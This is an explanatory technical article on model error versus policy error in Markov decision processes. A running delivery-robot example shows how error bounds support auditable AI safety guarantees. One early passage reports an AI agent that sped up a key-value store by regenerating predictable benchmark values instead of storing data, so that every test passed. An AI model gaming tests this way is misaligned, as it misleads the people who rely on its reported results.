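# Model error or policy error: where to put approximation when an agent's behavior must be guaranteed

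## What are the options, and what makes a guarantee auditable?

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, an autopilot, or a language model that sends email and runs code. To choose well, an agent needs some way to predict what its actions will lead to. A world model is a mathematical or executable description of how the world changes when the agent acts, and planning is the computation of good actions from such a description. Nobody can write a full description of a busy street or a hospital, and no computer could work through one, so engineers have to approximate somewhere. They can simplify the world into a model small enough to solve exactly, or they can keep its full complexity and accept an approximate rule for choosing actions, usually one that a neural network has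 learned from experience.

Both methods produce working agents, but they differ in what a developer can show an outsider. That difference now matters in practice for AI agents. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust AI companies that evaluate themselves, and they call for independent auditors who use non-public information to verify the companies' safety claims. These auditors need a claim they can check, which depends on where the approximation is. They have to determine how well the model matches the world if the approximation is in the model, or how far the policy falls short of the best one if it is in the policy.

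### A robot with two speeds

The usual formalism for both methods is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a table of probabilities for the next state. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each situation.

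Our example is a delivery robot with two states, working and broken. At each step, a working robot can travel Fast, which earns a reward of 1 and has a breakdown probability of 0.01, or Slow, which earns 0.8 and has a breakdown probability of 0.001. The robot gets the reward for a step even if it breaks at the end of that step. Breakdown is permanent, and a broken robot earns 0. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes a similar problem, in which a machine with ten states of repair wears down with use and an operator can reset it to perfect condition. Our robot cannot be repaired, so one bad step matters more.

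To compare policies, we add up their rewards over time. A discount factor, here 0.99, shrinks each reward by one percent for every step of delay, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of its original value. Hardt and Recht call discounting a mathematical convenience. It keeps the sum finite when the task has no end and makes the equations much easier to solve.

The value function V gives the expected discounted reward from a state onward. For a working robot that always travels Fast, V equals the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the next one, weighted by the 0.99 chance that the robot survives:

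V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, so V = 1 / (1 − 0.9801) = 50.3.

For always Slow the survival chance is 0.999:

V = 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.999 × V, so V = 0.8 / (1 − 0.98901) = 72.8.

These are the true values, and the cautious policy's is higher by 22.5. The Q-function gives the value of taking a particular action now and acting optimally afterwards. One Fast step followed by Slow forever is worth 1 + 0.9801 × 72.8, or about 72.3, which is 0.45 less than staying Slow throughout. Since no single departure from always Slow improves on it, that policy is optimal.

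These calculations use Bellman's equation, in which the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, starts from a guess of zero for every state and applies the equation repeatedly. A laptop can do this for the robot almost instantly. But as Hardt and Recht point out, the transition table of an MDP with S states and A actions has S²A entries, and exact solutions are efficient only in special cases. The robot's table has eight entries. With thirty on/off sensors and two actions, it would have more than two billion billion.

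### Where the error can sit

Four kinds of error can separate what an agent does from what people wanted.

Model error is the difference between what the world model predicts and what actually happens. For example, an engineer whose maintenance log happens to contain few Fast breakdowns may put their probability at 0.002 when it is really 0.01.

Solver error is the difference between the answer a planning algorithm returns and the exact solution of its model. Suppose every number in the robot's model is right, but the engineer stops value iteration after 30 sweeps. The planner then returns Fast, because over only 30 steps the extra 0.2 per step outweighs the risk of a breakdown. From the 31st sweep on, it returns Slow. More computing time eliminates this error, but it would not correct the engineer's wrong value of 0.002.

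Policy or value error is a broader notion, covering any difference between the policy or value function in use and the optimal one for a given model, whatever the cause. A planner stopped early produces this error, and so does a neural network whose few thousand training trips happened to favor Fast. The given model can be the world itself, treated as an MDP that nobody has written down.

The remaining kind, specification error, is a mistake in the written goal or safety rule. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns saved values on request. The agent increased throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test, but it had noticed that the benchmark's values were predictable and was regenerating them on the fly instead of storing them. The written requirements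 did not say that the store must keep the data it is given, which is a specification error. The test workload also did not resemble real data, which is a model error, and fixing either error would have left the other in place.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) presents a design in which sub-agents propose actions and a supervising agent checks each proposal against declared invariants before anything changes. The paper proves that the invariants hold whatever the sub-agents propose. Its guarantee does not cover poorly specified invariants, which the system will enforce faithfully while still misbehaving in practice.

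Specification error troubles both methods alike. The choice between them concerns the other three errors, and an inequality in the lecture notes *Approximate Planning* shows how they share out. Write J(π, M) for the expected discounted reward of policy π in the true world M, and M̂ for the estimated model. Let π* be the best policy in the world, π̃ the best policy in the model, and π̂ the policy the agent ends up using. Then

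J(π*, M) − J(π̂, M) ≤ 2 × max over π of |J(π, M) − J(π, M̂)| + [J(π̃, M̂) − J(π̂, M̂)].

The left side is the reward the agent loses in the real world. The first term on the right accounts for model error. It is twice the largest amount by which the model misjudges any policy, because the model can both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent picks. The bracket accounts for imperfect planning inside the model.

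Exact planning sets the bracket to zero, so the guarantee depends entirely on how well M̂ matches M. If an agent instead learns an approximate policy in a detailed simulator, the simulator is M̂. The first term may then be small, but no one knows how far the learned policy is from the best one in so large a model, so most of the uncertainty is in the bracket. If the agent learns its policy directly from the world, there is no M̂, and the loss on the left is its policy error. Most real systems mix these cases.

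An agent without a world model still makes assumptions about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes equipping AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, observes that these assumptions are implicit in the training data and implementation details. An auditor will have trouble finding them there.

### What an outsider can recheck

A guarantee about an agent is auditable when it has four parts: a stated property, stated assumptions, a bound, and evidence that a third party can recheck. For the robot, the property might be "no breakdown within 100 steps". The assumptions are that this version of the controller always outputs Slow, and that each Slow step breaks a working robot with probability at most 0.001, whatever happened before. Under these assumptions, the chance of a breakdown within 100 steps is at most 1 − 0.999^100, or about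 9.5 percent. The evidence is the controller's code, the trial records that support the 0.001 figure, and one line of arithmetic.

Drawing on ordinary auditing, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim auditable when it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. In the paper's example, an invented firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The checkable version is narrower: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March fell within a grant that a person had approved beforehand. The mail gateway delivered one email for which the authorization server's complete log holds no grant, which contradicts the claim. For another email, the server's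 log is lost, so the verdict is "undecidable".

Claims like the firm's concern past actions that left records, but a safety guarantee covers actions the agent has not taken yet. It must therefore rely on assumptions and a bound, which need to be stated as carefully as the property itself. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the risks of learned world models, says a safety claim should state the domain, threat condition, time horizon and version under which the developers tested it. Brundage and colleagues say audit findings should carry explicit validity conditions and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. Under that rule, fitting the robot with a heavier battery would void the 9.5 percent figure until new trials support it.

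### Safe in the model, safe in the world

A proof about an agent is always about some mathematical object. When that object is a world model, the proof shows that the agent is safe in the model. Smith (1985) illustrated the difficulty in *The Limits of Correctness*, written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, with a 1960 incident in which an American missile-warning system mistook the rising moon for an attack. If the system's specification didn't account for the moon, proving that the system met it would not have prevented the false alarm. Krentsel and colleagues apply the same point to software written by AI agents. For fixed requirements and a fixed environment model, a sound proof can rule out every violation inside the model, but it cannot show that the model fits the world. They argue that in an open, changing world nothing can certify this in general.

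One option is to guarantee only properties that need no world model. For example, a reader can check "the controller never outputs Fast" from the code, because it concerns only the controller's inputs and outputs. But many desirable safety properties, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, relate the agent's inputs to outcomes, such as whether the robot breaks down, and nobody can verify those without a world model.

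Applying a guarantee about the model to the real world requires a further premise, and Dalrymple and colleagues give its simplest form. Suppose a policy provably meets a safety rule in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then we should believe that the policy meets the rule in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 90 percent over 100 steps and 37 percent over 1,000. So even if the proof in the model is perfect, the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. The guarantee also relies on the value of ε, which no computation inside the model can establish because it depends on the world.

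### Lost reward and the probability of harm

The inequality from *Approximate Planning* bounds lost reward, as does much of the theory of planning and learning. Such a bound is not a safety guarantee, though it is easy to mistake for one. For example, a robot that takes one Fast step and then travels Slow forever loses only 0.45 out of an achievable value of 72.8, or 0.6 percent, but its breakdown probability is ten times higher during that step.

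Worse, the best policy may be dangerous. Hardt and Recht stress that engineers design cost functions rather than find them in nature. If the robot's designer had set the reward for a Slow step at 0.5, always Slow would be worth 45.5 and always Fast would be optimal. A robot following that optimal policy loses no reward, but it has a 63 percent chance of breaking down within 100 steps. Hardt and Recht also warn that a small regret proves little when the comparison policy is poor, because regret is the reward an agent forgoes relative to that policy.

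A common remedy is to measure harm separately from reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the popular version, in which a cost function marks unsafe states and actions, and the expected discounted sum of costs must stay below a threshold. This sum has the same form as a value function, so the same algorithms and error bounds apply, but it is still an average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a limit on expected cost does not keep every run within the limit. Its theorem guarantees that, with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, every policy the algorithm selects meets the limit on average.

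The robot example shows how much an average can differ from a probability. Suppose each step that ends with the robot broken has a cost of 1. Under the always Slow policy, the expected cost over 100 steps is 4.9, but about 90 percent of runs have no cost. The rest have an average cost of 51, because a broken robot stays broken.

A tight enough limit on an average can still bound a probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constrains a cost so that, without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of any unsafe step is then also at most δ, because every run that contains one adds at least 1 to the count. The reverse does not hold, and the paper notes that the two conditions are not equivalent. Always Slow, for example, keeps the breakdown probability over 100 steps below 10 percent, but the expected-count rule with δ =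 0.1 would reject it because its expected count is 4.9.

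## What does a small model error cost after exact planning?

Suppose the delivery robot's engineer has almost no records of Fast trips and assumes they are as safe as Slow ones. The model then puts Fast's breakdown probability at 0.001, when it is really 0.01. Every other number is right, and the planner solves the model exactly. In the model, Fast has a higher reward than Slow and the same risk, so the planner chooses always Fast and predicts a value of 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) = 91.0. The policy's true value is 50.3, which is 22.5 less than the value of always Slow. The model is even further off on safety, putting the chance of a breakdown within 100 steps at 9.5 percent when it is really 63.4 percent.

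An auditor would not know the true probability. At best, they might have evidence that no probability in the model is off by more than 0.009. What could they conclude from that about the policy's value and loss?

### From a wrong probability to a wrong value

The standard tool is the simulation lemma, which bounds the error in a policy's predicted value by the error in the model's transition probabilities. It goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which used it to analyze how an agent can explore an unknown MDP efficiently.

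Let ε be the largest amount of probability the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. For the robot, ε is 0.009, because the model moves that much of Fast's probability from "broken" to "working". Most papers use the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which is 2ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This upper limit is called the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of steps that matter, and for the robot it is 100.

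Now fix a policy. Let V be its true value function and V̂ its value function in the model, and let P and P̂ be the true and modeled distributions over the next state. Both value functions satisfy Bellman's equation with the same reward, so the reward cancels when we subtract one equation from the other. Adding and subtracting the average of V̂ under P then gives

V̂(s) − V(s) = γ × [average of V̂ under P̂ − average of V̂ under P] + γ × [average of (V̂ − V) under P].

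The first bracket is the error from a single prediction. Model and world disagree about where a share ε of the probability goes, and no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ), so this bracket is at most ε/(1 − γ). The second bracket is the value error at the next state. If D is the largest value error at any state, then

D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, so D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), appears twice in the bound. One wrong prediction can put the agent in the wrong state for good, which causes an error of up to 1/(1 − γ). The agent can also meet a wrong prediction at every step, so the errors add up over another 1/(1 − γ). For the robot, the bound is 0.99 × 0.009 / 0.01² = 89.1, and the actual error is 91.0 − 50.3 = 40.7.

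An error in the predicted reward also repeats at every step, but it doesn't move the agent to a different state, so the resulting value error grows only linearly with the horizon. If the engineer had misjudged a reward, rather than a probability, by 0.009, the value error would be at most 0.9. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same comparison and calls the transition term quadratic in the horizon. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls it linear. Both describe the same formula, but Jiang treats the range of possible values as a given constant, although that range is itself proportional to the horizon.

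### Why the loss bound doubles

The lemma compares one policy in two worlds. The loss from exact planning compares two policies in one world: π*, the best policy in the real world, and π̃, the best policy in the model. Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), get from one to the other by splitting the loss into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̃) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̃)] + [V̂(π̃) − V(π̃)].

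Exact planning makes π̃ the best policy in the model, so the middle bracket is never positive and the usual bound drops it. Each of the outer two brackets is the value error of a single policy, and together they produce the factor of two in the inequality from *Approximate Planning*. The lemma applies to both, so the loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)².

For the robot, the three brackets are 0, −18.2 and 40.7, which add up to the loss of 22.5. The model is accurate for the always Slow policy, so only the last bracket adds to the loss. The general bound allows for errors in both outer brackets and comes to 178.2. No policy can lose more than 100 on this scale, so the bound gives the auditor no useful information.

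To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the auditor would need to know every transition probability to within about 0.00005. The required accuracy rises quickly with the horizon, so a robot with an effective horizon of 200 steps would need probabilities about four times as accurate for the same guarantee.

### A bound that stays on the scale

The standard proof overstates the damage because it adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step. For the robot, the total passes 1 after 112 steps, even though the model can't misplace more than a probability of 1. Lobel and Parr point out that the overestimate becomes severe when the L1 error is larger than 1 − γ. The robot's L1 error is 0.018, and its 1 − γ is 0.01.

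Their proof tracks the overlap between the true and the predicted distribution over states. It starts at 1, and each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε of it, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε)^t. Only the probability outside the overlap can cause a value error. Summing over all steps, with rewards known exactly, gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

The transition error acts like a lower discount factor. For the robot, γ(1 − ε) is 0.98109, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 52.9. The value error is therefore at most 47.1, close to the actual 40.7. No general bound in terms of γ and ε can be smaller, because Lobel and Parr construct two worlds whose values differ by exactly this amount. In terms of the robot, it earns 1 at every step and never breaks in one world, while in the other it breaks with probability 0.009 per step.

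The improvement matters only for large errors. With ε = 0.0001, the standard lemma gives a bound of 0.99 and the tight one gives 0.98. Lobel and Parr show that the standard bound is the best straight-line approximation to theirs near zero error.

Doubling 47.1 gives a bound of 94.2 on the loss. This is below 100 but still useless, since the best policy earns only 72.8 and no policy can lose more than that. An auditor with good data on Slow can get a tighter bound from the three brackets. The first is close to 0, the middle one is −18.2, which anyone can compute from the model, and the last is at most 47.1. The loss is therefore at most about 28.9, and the actual loss is 22.5. Most of the slack in the general formula came from not using what the auditor already knew about the first two brackets.

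The overlap argument also bounds harm directly. A broken robot stays broken, so the chance of a breakdown within 100 steps is the chance of being broken after the 100th. The model's estimate of this chance can be off by at most 1 − 0.991^100, or 59.5 percentage points. The model predicts 9.5 percent, so the true chance is at most 69 percent, not far above the actual 63.4. The bound has the same form as the (1 − ε)^n of Dalrymple and colleagues. It depends on ε and the number of steps but not on the reward function, so it holds even if the designer chose the rewards badly. To keep this error below one percentage point over 100 steps, ε must be no more than about 0.0001.

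### Measuring errors by their consequences

So far, ε has counted all misplaced probability alike, whether the model confuses two nearly identical states or a working robot with a broken one. An alternative is to measure how much the misplaced probability changes the expected value of the next state. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, trace a bound of this kind back to work from 1978:

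loss ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × max over states and actions of |average of V̂* under P − average of V̂* under P̂|.

Here V̂* is the model's own optimal value function, which the planner has already computed. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári stress that the model can be wrong about many things as long as it predicts the average of V̂* correctly. If the averages agree exactly, V̂* also solves Bellman's equation in the real world, so the policy is optimal there. This answers their question of whether the criterion is a self-fulfilling prophecy, given that V̂* comes from the model being judged.

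For the robot, V̂* is 91.0 when working and 0 when broken, so the mismatch is 0.009 × 91.0 = 0.82 and the bound is 162. This is only slightly below 178 because the model's error concerns whether the robot is working or broken, the one distinction that matters. The gain can be much greater in a larger problem. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a room where a television shows static. A model that leaves out the static predicts the next image badly but still gives every policy the correct value.

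Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, prove the same inequality and another that uses the true optimal value function V* instead of V̂*. The V* version has an extra factor of the horizon and gives about 13,000 for the robot. Its advantage is that V* does not depend on the data used to fit the model, so ordinary sampling-error formulas apply to it, as Jamieson explains in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, lecture slides from the University of Washington.

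Jamieson also shows how much data this saves, under the favorable assumption that the engineer can try any action in any state as often as they like. With S states and A actions, an elementary argument guarantees accurate predictions of every policy's value with a number of samples that grows as S²A. Finding one near-optimal policy takes a number that grows only as SA, because the model just has to get the average of V* right for each state and action. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do this with fewer samples than fitting a model and planning in it exactly. That is a strong argument for putting the approximation in the model, but the number of samples is still large, partly because it also grows with the cube of the horizon. For a loss of at most 1, the robot would need on the order of a million trials per state and action, and a million Fast steps would break about 10,000 robots.

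Distances between states offer another refinement. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will stop at 2.00 meters and it stops at 2.01. All the probability is then in the wrong place, so ε is 1, the worst possible score for an error of one centimeter. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far the probability has to move on average to turn one distribution into the other, which here is 0.01 meters. Zhou and colleagues bound the loss by

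2γ/(1 − γ) × L × W,

where W is the largest Wasserstein distance between model and world for any state and action, and L is the most that V̂* can change per meter. If L is 3 and no prediction is off by more than a centimeter, the loss is at most 5.9. The bound holds even if the policy itself switches abruptly from one action to another.

The value function, however, must be smooth. At the edge of a loading dock, one centimeter can separate a working robot from a broken one. If the value falls from 70 to 0 over that distance, L is 7,000 and the bound is useless. Jiang suggests that this partly explains the bad reputation of learned world models. Many of them are trained to predict a single next state close to the observed one, but that closeness guarantees accurate values only if the value function is smooth.

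Zhou and colleagues also analyze the long-run average cost per step. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears from the bound. But a long-run average can miss irreversible harm. The robot eventually breaks under either policy, so both have a long-run average reward of 0, and this measure shows no loss from using the wrong model.

### When costs have no upper limit

All the bounds above assume that rewards or costs stay within a fixed range. Control engineers often use a cost that grows with the square of the distance from a target, which has no maximum. *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual guarantee then fails. Suppose the best policy costs 2.0x² from a distance x, and the policy from the wrong model costs 2.1x². The second policy is five percent worse, but the difference of 0.1x²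 grows without limit, so no finite bound on it holds for every state.

Bozkurt and colleagues divide the difference at each state by a weight w(s) that grows along with the cost. With w = 1 + x², the weighted difference in the example never exceeds 0.1. Their basic bound is

max over s of [extra cost from s / w(s)] ≤ 2/(1 − γκ) × weighted mismatch,

where the mismatch compares one step of Bellman's equation in the model and in the world, starting from V̂*. The number κ limits how fast the weight can grow: from any state, the expected weight at the next step must be at most κ times the current one, and γκ must be below 1. The inequality with the Wasserstein distance is a special case of their results, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

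Weights can also help when costs are bounded. In one of Bozkurt and colleagues' examples, a shop's stock can range from −500 to 500 items, where negative stock means unfilled orders. The model puts average demand at 5 items a day instead of the true 4, and its storage cost is slightly too low. Once stock levels settle, the planner's policy keeps them between −8 and 2. An unweighted bound has to cover the worst error anywhere, including at 500 items. The weighted bound has a larger horizon factor, about 5.1 instead of 4, but it is substantially tighter in the range where the shop operates.

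For an auditor, the condition on κ is the difficult one. It must hold for the model's optimal policy in the real world, so someone has to show that this policy won't drive the real system toward ever more extreme states, which is already a safety claim about the world. The tightness of the bound also depends on the weights, and Bozkurt and colleagues leave open how to choose them.

### Errors count where the agent goes

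The shop example points to a more general way of tightening these bounds. An error in a state that the agent never visits costs nothing, and one in a rarely visited state costs little. Jiang states the simulation lemma in a form that takes this into account and is an equality, not a bound:

The difference V̂ − V equals γ/(1 − γ) times the average one-step error in V̂, weighted by how often the policy visits each state in the real world.

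When the robot always chooses Fast, the working state accounts for 50.25 percent of discounted visits. The one-step error is 0.009 × 91.0 in that state and zero in the broken state. The formula gives 99 × 0.5025 × 0.009 × 91.0 = 40.7, which matches the actual error exactly. The standard bound of 89.1 comes from the same product with 100 in place of 91.0 and 1 in place of 0.5025. It assumes that the model's prediction is wrong at every step, although the error no longer occurs once the robot breaks.

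Nobody knows the visit frequencies before deployment, because they depend on the true transition probabilities. The model's estimate, which has the robot working for 91 percent of the discounted time, is wrong because the model's transition probabilities are wrong. Jamieson's version of the lemma uses the model's visit frequencies and is also exact, but it measures the one-step error with the true value function V, which is just as unknown.

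The training data also contain visit frequencies, but these reflect the policy that collected the data. Suppose the log has 10,000 steps taken by a working robot, 100 of them Fast. The model is right about Slow and off by 0.009 about Fast, so its average error over the log is 0.00009. If an auditor put this average into the simulation lemma, the value error would seem to be at most 0.9. But the model's error about Fast leads the planner to choose Fast at every step. The resulting policy takes Fast 100 times as often as the log does, which raises the bound by the same factor, back to 89.1. Dann and colleagues describe the same problem, noting that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

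Two repairs appear in the literature, and both require knowing how the new policy differs from the old one. Jiang multiplies the average error by the largest ratio of the new policy's visits to the data's, which works only if that ratio is finite. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second simulation lemma with an extra term for the divergence between the two policies. The auditor can compute this divergence from the policies alone, but it is large whenever planning has changed the agent's behavior a lot.

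Dann and colleagues train the model to keep its value error small for every policy the planner might choose, so they don't have to rely on one set of visits. The other option is to run the chosen policy in the real world and record which states it visits. But for this robot, a 100-step trial has a 63 percent chance of ending in the breakdown the guarantee was supposed to prevent.

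## What does an error in the value function or policy cost?

Suppose the delivery robot's developer trains a neural network to learn the Q-function from experience, without specifying the breakdown probabilities. The robot acts greedily, meaning it takes whichever action has the higher estimate. For a working robot, the optimal Q-values are 72.79 for Slow and 72.34 for Fast. If the network estimates 72.56 for Slow and 72.57 for Fast, each estimate is off by only 0.23, but the robot chooses Fast until it breaks. The resulting loss is 22.5, the same as the loss from the engineer's wrong breakdown probability.

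### From wrong values to a worse policy

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) bounds how much performance an agent can lose by acting on an approximate value function. Singh and Yee credit the basic result to a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas, tighten it slightly and extend it to Q-functions.

Suppose no Q estimate is off by more than ε. Take the state where the greedy policy loses the most, and call that loss L. Let a be the best action there and b the action that the greedy policy takes. The estimate for b is at least as high as the estimate for a, and each is off by at most ε, so the true value of b is at most 2ε below that of a. After taking b, the agent arrives in a state where it can again lose at most L, discounted by γ. Therefore

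L ≤ 2ε + γL, so L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

The greedy policy does no worse than one that loses 2ε at every step. For the robot, the bound is 2 × 0.23 / 0.01 = 46, about twice the actual loss. Like the simulation lemma, the bound includes mistakes after the robot has broken.

The developer could learn V instead of Q. A V-function doesn't rank actions by itself, so the robot needs a model to look one step ahead. For each action, the robot adds the reward to the discounted average of V̂ over the possible next states. If the model is exact and V̂ is off by at most ε, each action's score is off by at most γε. By the same argument, the loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

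With γ = 0.99 the two bounds are nearly equal, but the robot tolerates far larger errors in V than in Q. If V̂ is correctly 0 for a broken robot, the lookahead scores differ by

score of Slow − score of Fast = 0.99 × 0.009 × V̂(working) − 0.2.

This is positive whenever V̂(working) is above 22.4. The true value is 72.8, so the robot still chooses Slow if the estimate is 50 too low or any amount too high.

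The reason is that both actions almost always leave the robot working, so an error in V̂(working) enters both scores and more than 99 percent of it cancels in the comparison. The choice depends on the difference of 0.009 in breakdown probability, which the model supplies exactly. A Q network that overestimated both actions by 20 would also lead the robot to choose correctly, but the network has to get the small difference right by itself, as the gap between two separate estimates whose errors can point in opposite directions.

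Even if V̂ is too low for the working state and too high for the broken one, the choice changes only when both errors exceed 25.2. For Q the threshold is 0.224, which is 112 times smaller. This advantage over Q disappears when the actions lead to different places, such as two loading docks, and V̂ is too high for one and too low for the other. The errors then don't cancel, so the comparison between actions can be off by the full 2γε. The advantage also disappears when the model is wrong. The engineer's model from before assigns both actions the same risk, so the robot picks Fast even if V̂ is perfect.

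Other approximations also increase the bound on the loss. If the rewards used in the lookahead are off by at most α, Singh and Yee's bound grows by 2α/(1 − γ). A robot that chooses a steering angle can't try every angle, so it may miss the best-scoring one. If its choice always scores within η of the best, this adds at most η/(1 − γ) to the loss, according to the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023).

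Singh and Yee note that computing ε requires knowing the optimal value function, although the amount by which V̂ violates Bellman's equation gives an upper bound on ε. They also caution that an agent can have a small loss and still fail at its task. Suppose an agent's only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away, and the discount factor is 0.9. Reaching the goal is then worth about 0.00003 at the start, so an agent that never reaches it has almost no loss.

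### Errors that build up over many rounds

These bounds start from the error in the finished value function. Learning algorithms produce that function over many rounds, and each round adds an error of its own. In approximate value iteration, the algorithm applies Bellman's equation to its current estimates and then fits a network to the results, with a fitting error of up to δ. Let D be the largest error in the estimates. Bellman's equation shrinks the old error by a factor of γ and the fit adds a new one, so, as *Approximate Planning* shows, D settles at no more than

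D ≤ γD + δ, so D ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

An agent that chooses actions by looking one step ahead with these estimates can lose up to 2γD/(1 − γ), which equals 2γδ/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from errors accumulating during learning, and the other from the agent acting on those errors at every step.

Approximate policy iteration has the same bound. It alternates between estimating the current policy's value function and switching to the policy that is greedy for that estimate. Without errors, each round multiplies the remaining loss by at most γ. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) points out that when estimates are off by up to δ, a switch can make the policy worse by as much as 2γδ/(1 − γ). The loss L then satisfies L ≤ γL + 2γδ/(1 − γ), which again gives L ≤ 2γδ/(1 − γ)². *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that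 such errors can make the algorithm oscillate or diverge even with a known model or unlimited data.

Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, show that this bound can't be improved, though many researchers had thought it too pessimistic to matter. They prove that an example already known to reach the bound for policy iteration also reaches it for value iteration.

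The example is a chain of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In every state above 1, the agent can move down one state without penalty or stay and incur a penalty. State 1 has no penalty, so the best policy is always to move down until the agent reaches it. The algorithm starts with the correct values. In round k it makes an error of −δ at state k and +δ at state k + 1. Each round also carries the old errors one state up the chain, where the new ones add to them. Eventually one state is undervalued by almost δ/(1 − γ), and the state above it is overvalued by the same amount. In the upper state, the algorithm therefore undervalues moving and overvalues staying. Scherrer and Lesner set the penalty so that the two options tie, and the algorithm may then choose to stay. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the penalty approaches 1.98 per step. An agent that incurs it forever loses 198, which equals the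 bound.

The delivery robot's choice of action is much less sensitive to error. Suppose every round of value iteration puts Slow's Q-value too low by δ and Fast's too high by δ. The choice switches from Slow to Fast only when δ reaches 0.16. By then the estimated value of a working robot is 14.6 too low, but most of that error affects both actions equally.

Scherrer and Lesner also found a way to remove one horizon factor. The agent cycles through the last m policies that the algorithm produced, newest first, instead of running only the last one. In the chain, only the newest policy stays in the critical state, so the agent is fined once, moves on at the next step and loses 1.98 instead of 198. In general, cycling through the last 100 policies tightens the bound by a factor of 63 when γ = 0.99, but an auditor then has 100 policies to inspect. As m grows, the bound approaches 2γδ/(1 − γ).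 *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2013) extends this to a family of algorithms that includes both value and policy iteration.

### Mistakes made directly in the policy

Some agents have no value function to inspect, only a network that outputs actions. For these, Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma gives the loss exactly. It uses the advantage A_π(s, a), the amount gained by taking action a once in state s and then following policy π, compared with following π from the start. For any two policies π and π′,

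J(π′) − J(π) = expected sum over steps t of γ^t × A_π(s_t, a_t), along runs of π′.

This follows from writing each advantage as the reward at that step, plus γ times V_π at the next state, minus V_π at the current state. When we add these up with discounting, every V_π cancels except the one at the start, leaving the total discounted reward of π′ minus the value of π.

For the robot, let π always choose Slow and π′ always choose Fast. Each Fast step has an advantage of −0.449 while the robot works, and always choosing Fast gives 50.25 discounted working steps. The product is −22.5, as expected.

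The lemma also shows why a policy's error rate is a poor guide to its loss, so an auditor has to know how much value the mistakes lose as well as how often they happen. If the network outputs Slow 99 percent of the time and Fast, at random, the other 1 percent, the loss is 0.40. Suppose a new action, driving off the loading dock, replaces Fast in those steps. It earns nothing and always breaks the robot. The error rate is still 1 percent, but each error now loses 72.8 in value, and the policy's loss is 34.9.

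Each way of applying the lemma requires an unknown quantity. If π is the optimal policy and π′ the deployed one, an auditor can record which states the deployed agent visits, but computing the advantages requires the optimal Q-function. If the roles are reversed, the auditor can estimate the advantages by trying other actions and then following the deployed policy, but the lemma weights them by how often the optimal policy visits each state, which nobody has observed.

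Using the deployed policy's visits instead can understate the loss. When the robot always travels Fast, switching to Slow for one step gains only 0.248. Multiplying that by the robot's own 50.25 working steps gives a loss of 12.5, but the true loss is 22.5 because a Slow robot works for 91 discounted steps. Kakade and Langford, like Jiang, correct for this by multiplying by the largest ratio of visits, here 1.81. That ratio can be very large. In one of their examples, two of three actions lead away from a goal at the end of a corridor of 50 states. An agent acting at random needs about 10^15 steps to reach the goal, so in any feasible trial every action looks equally useless and the policy appears impossible to improve.

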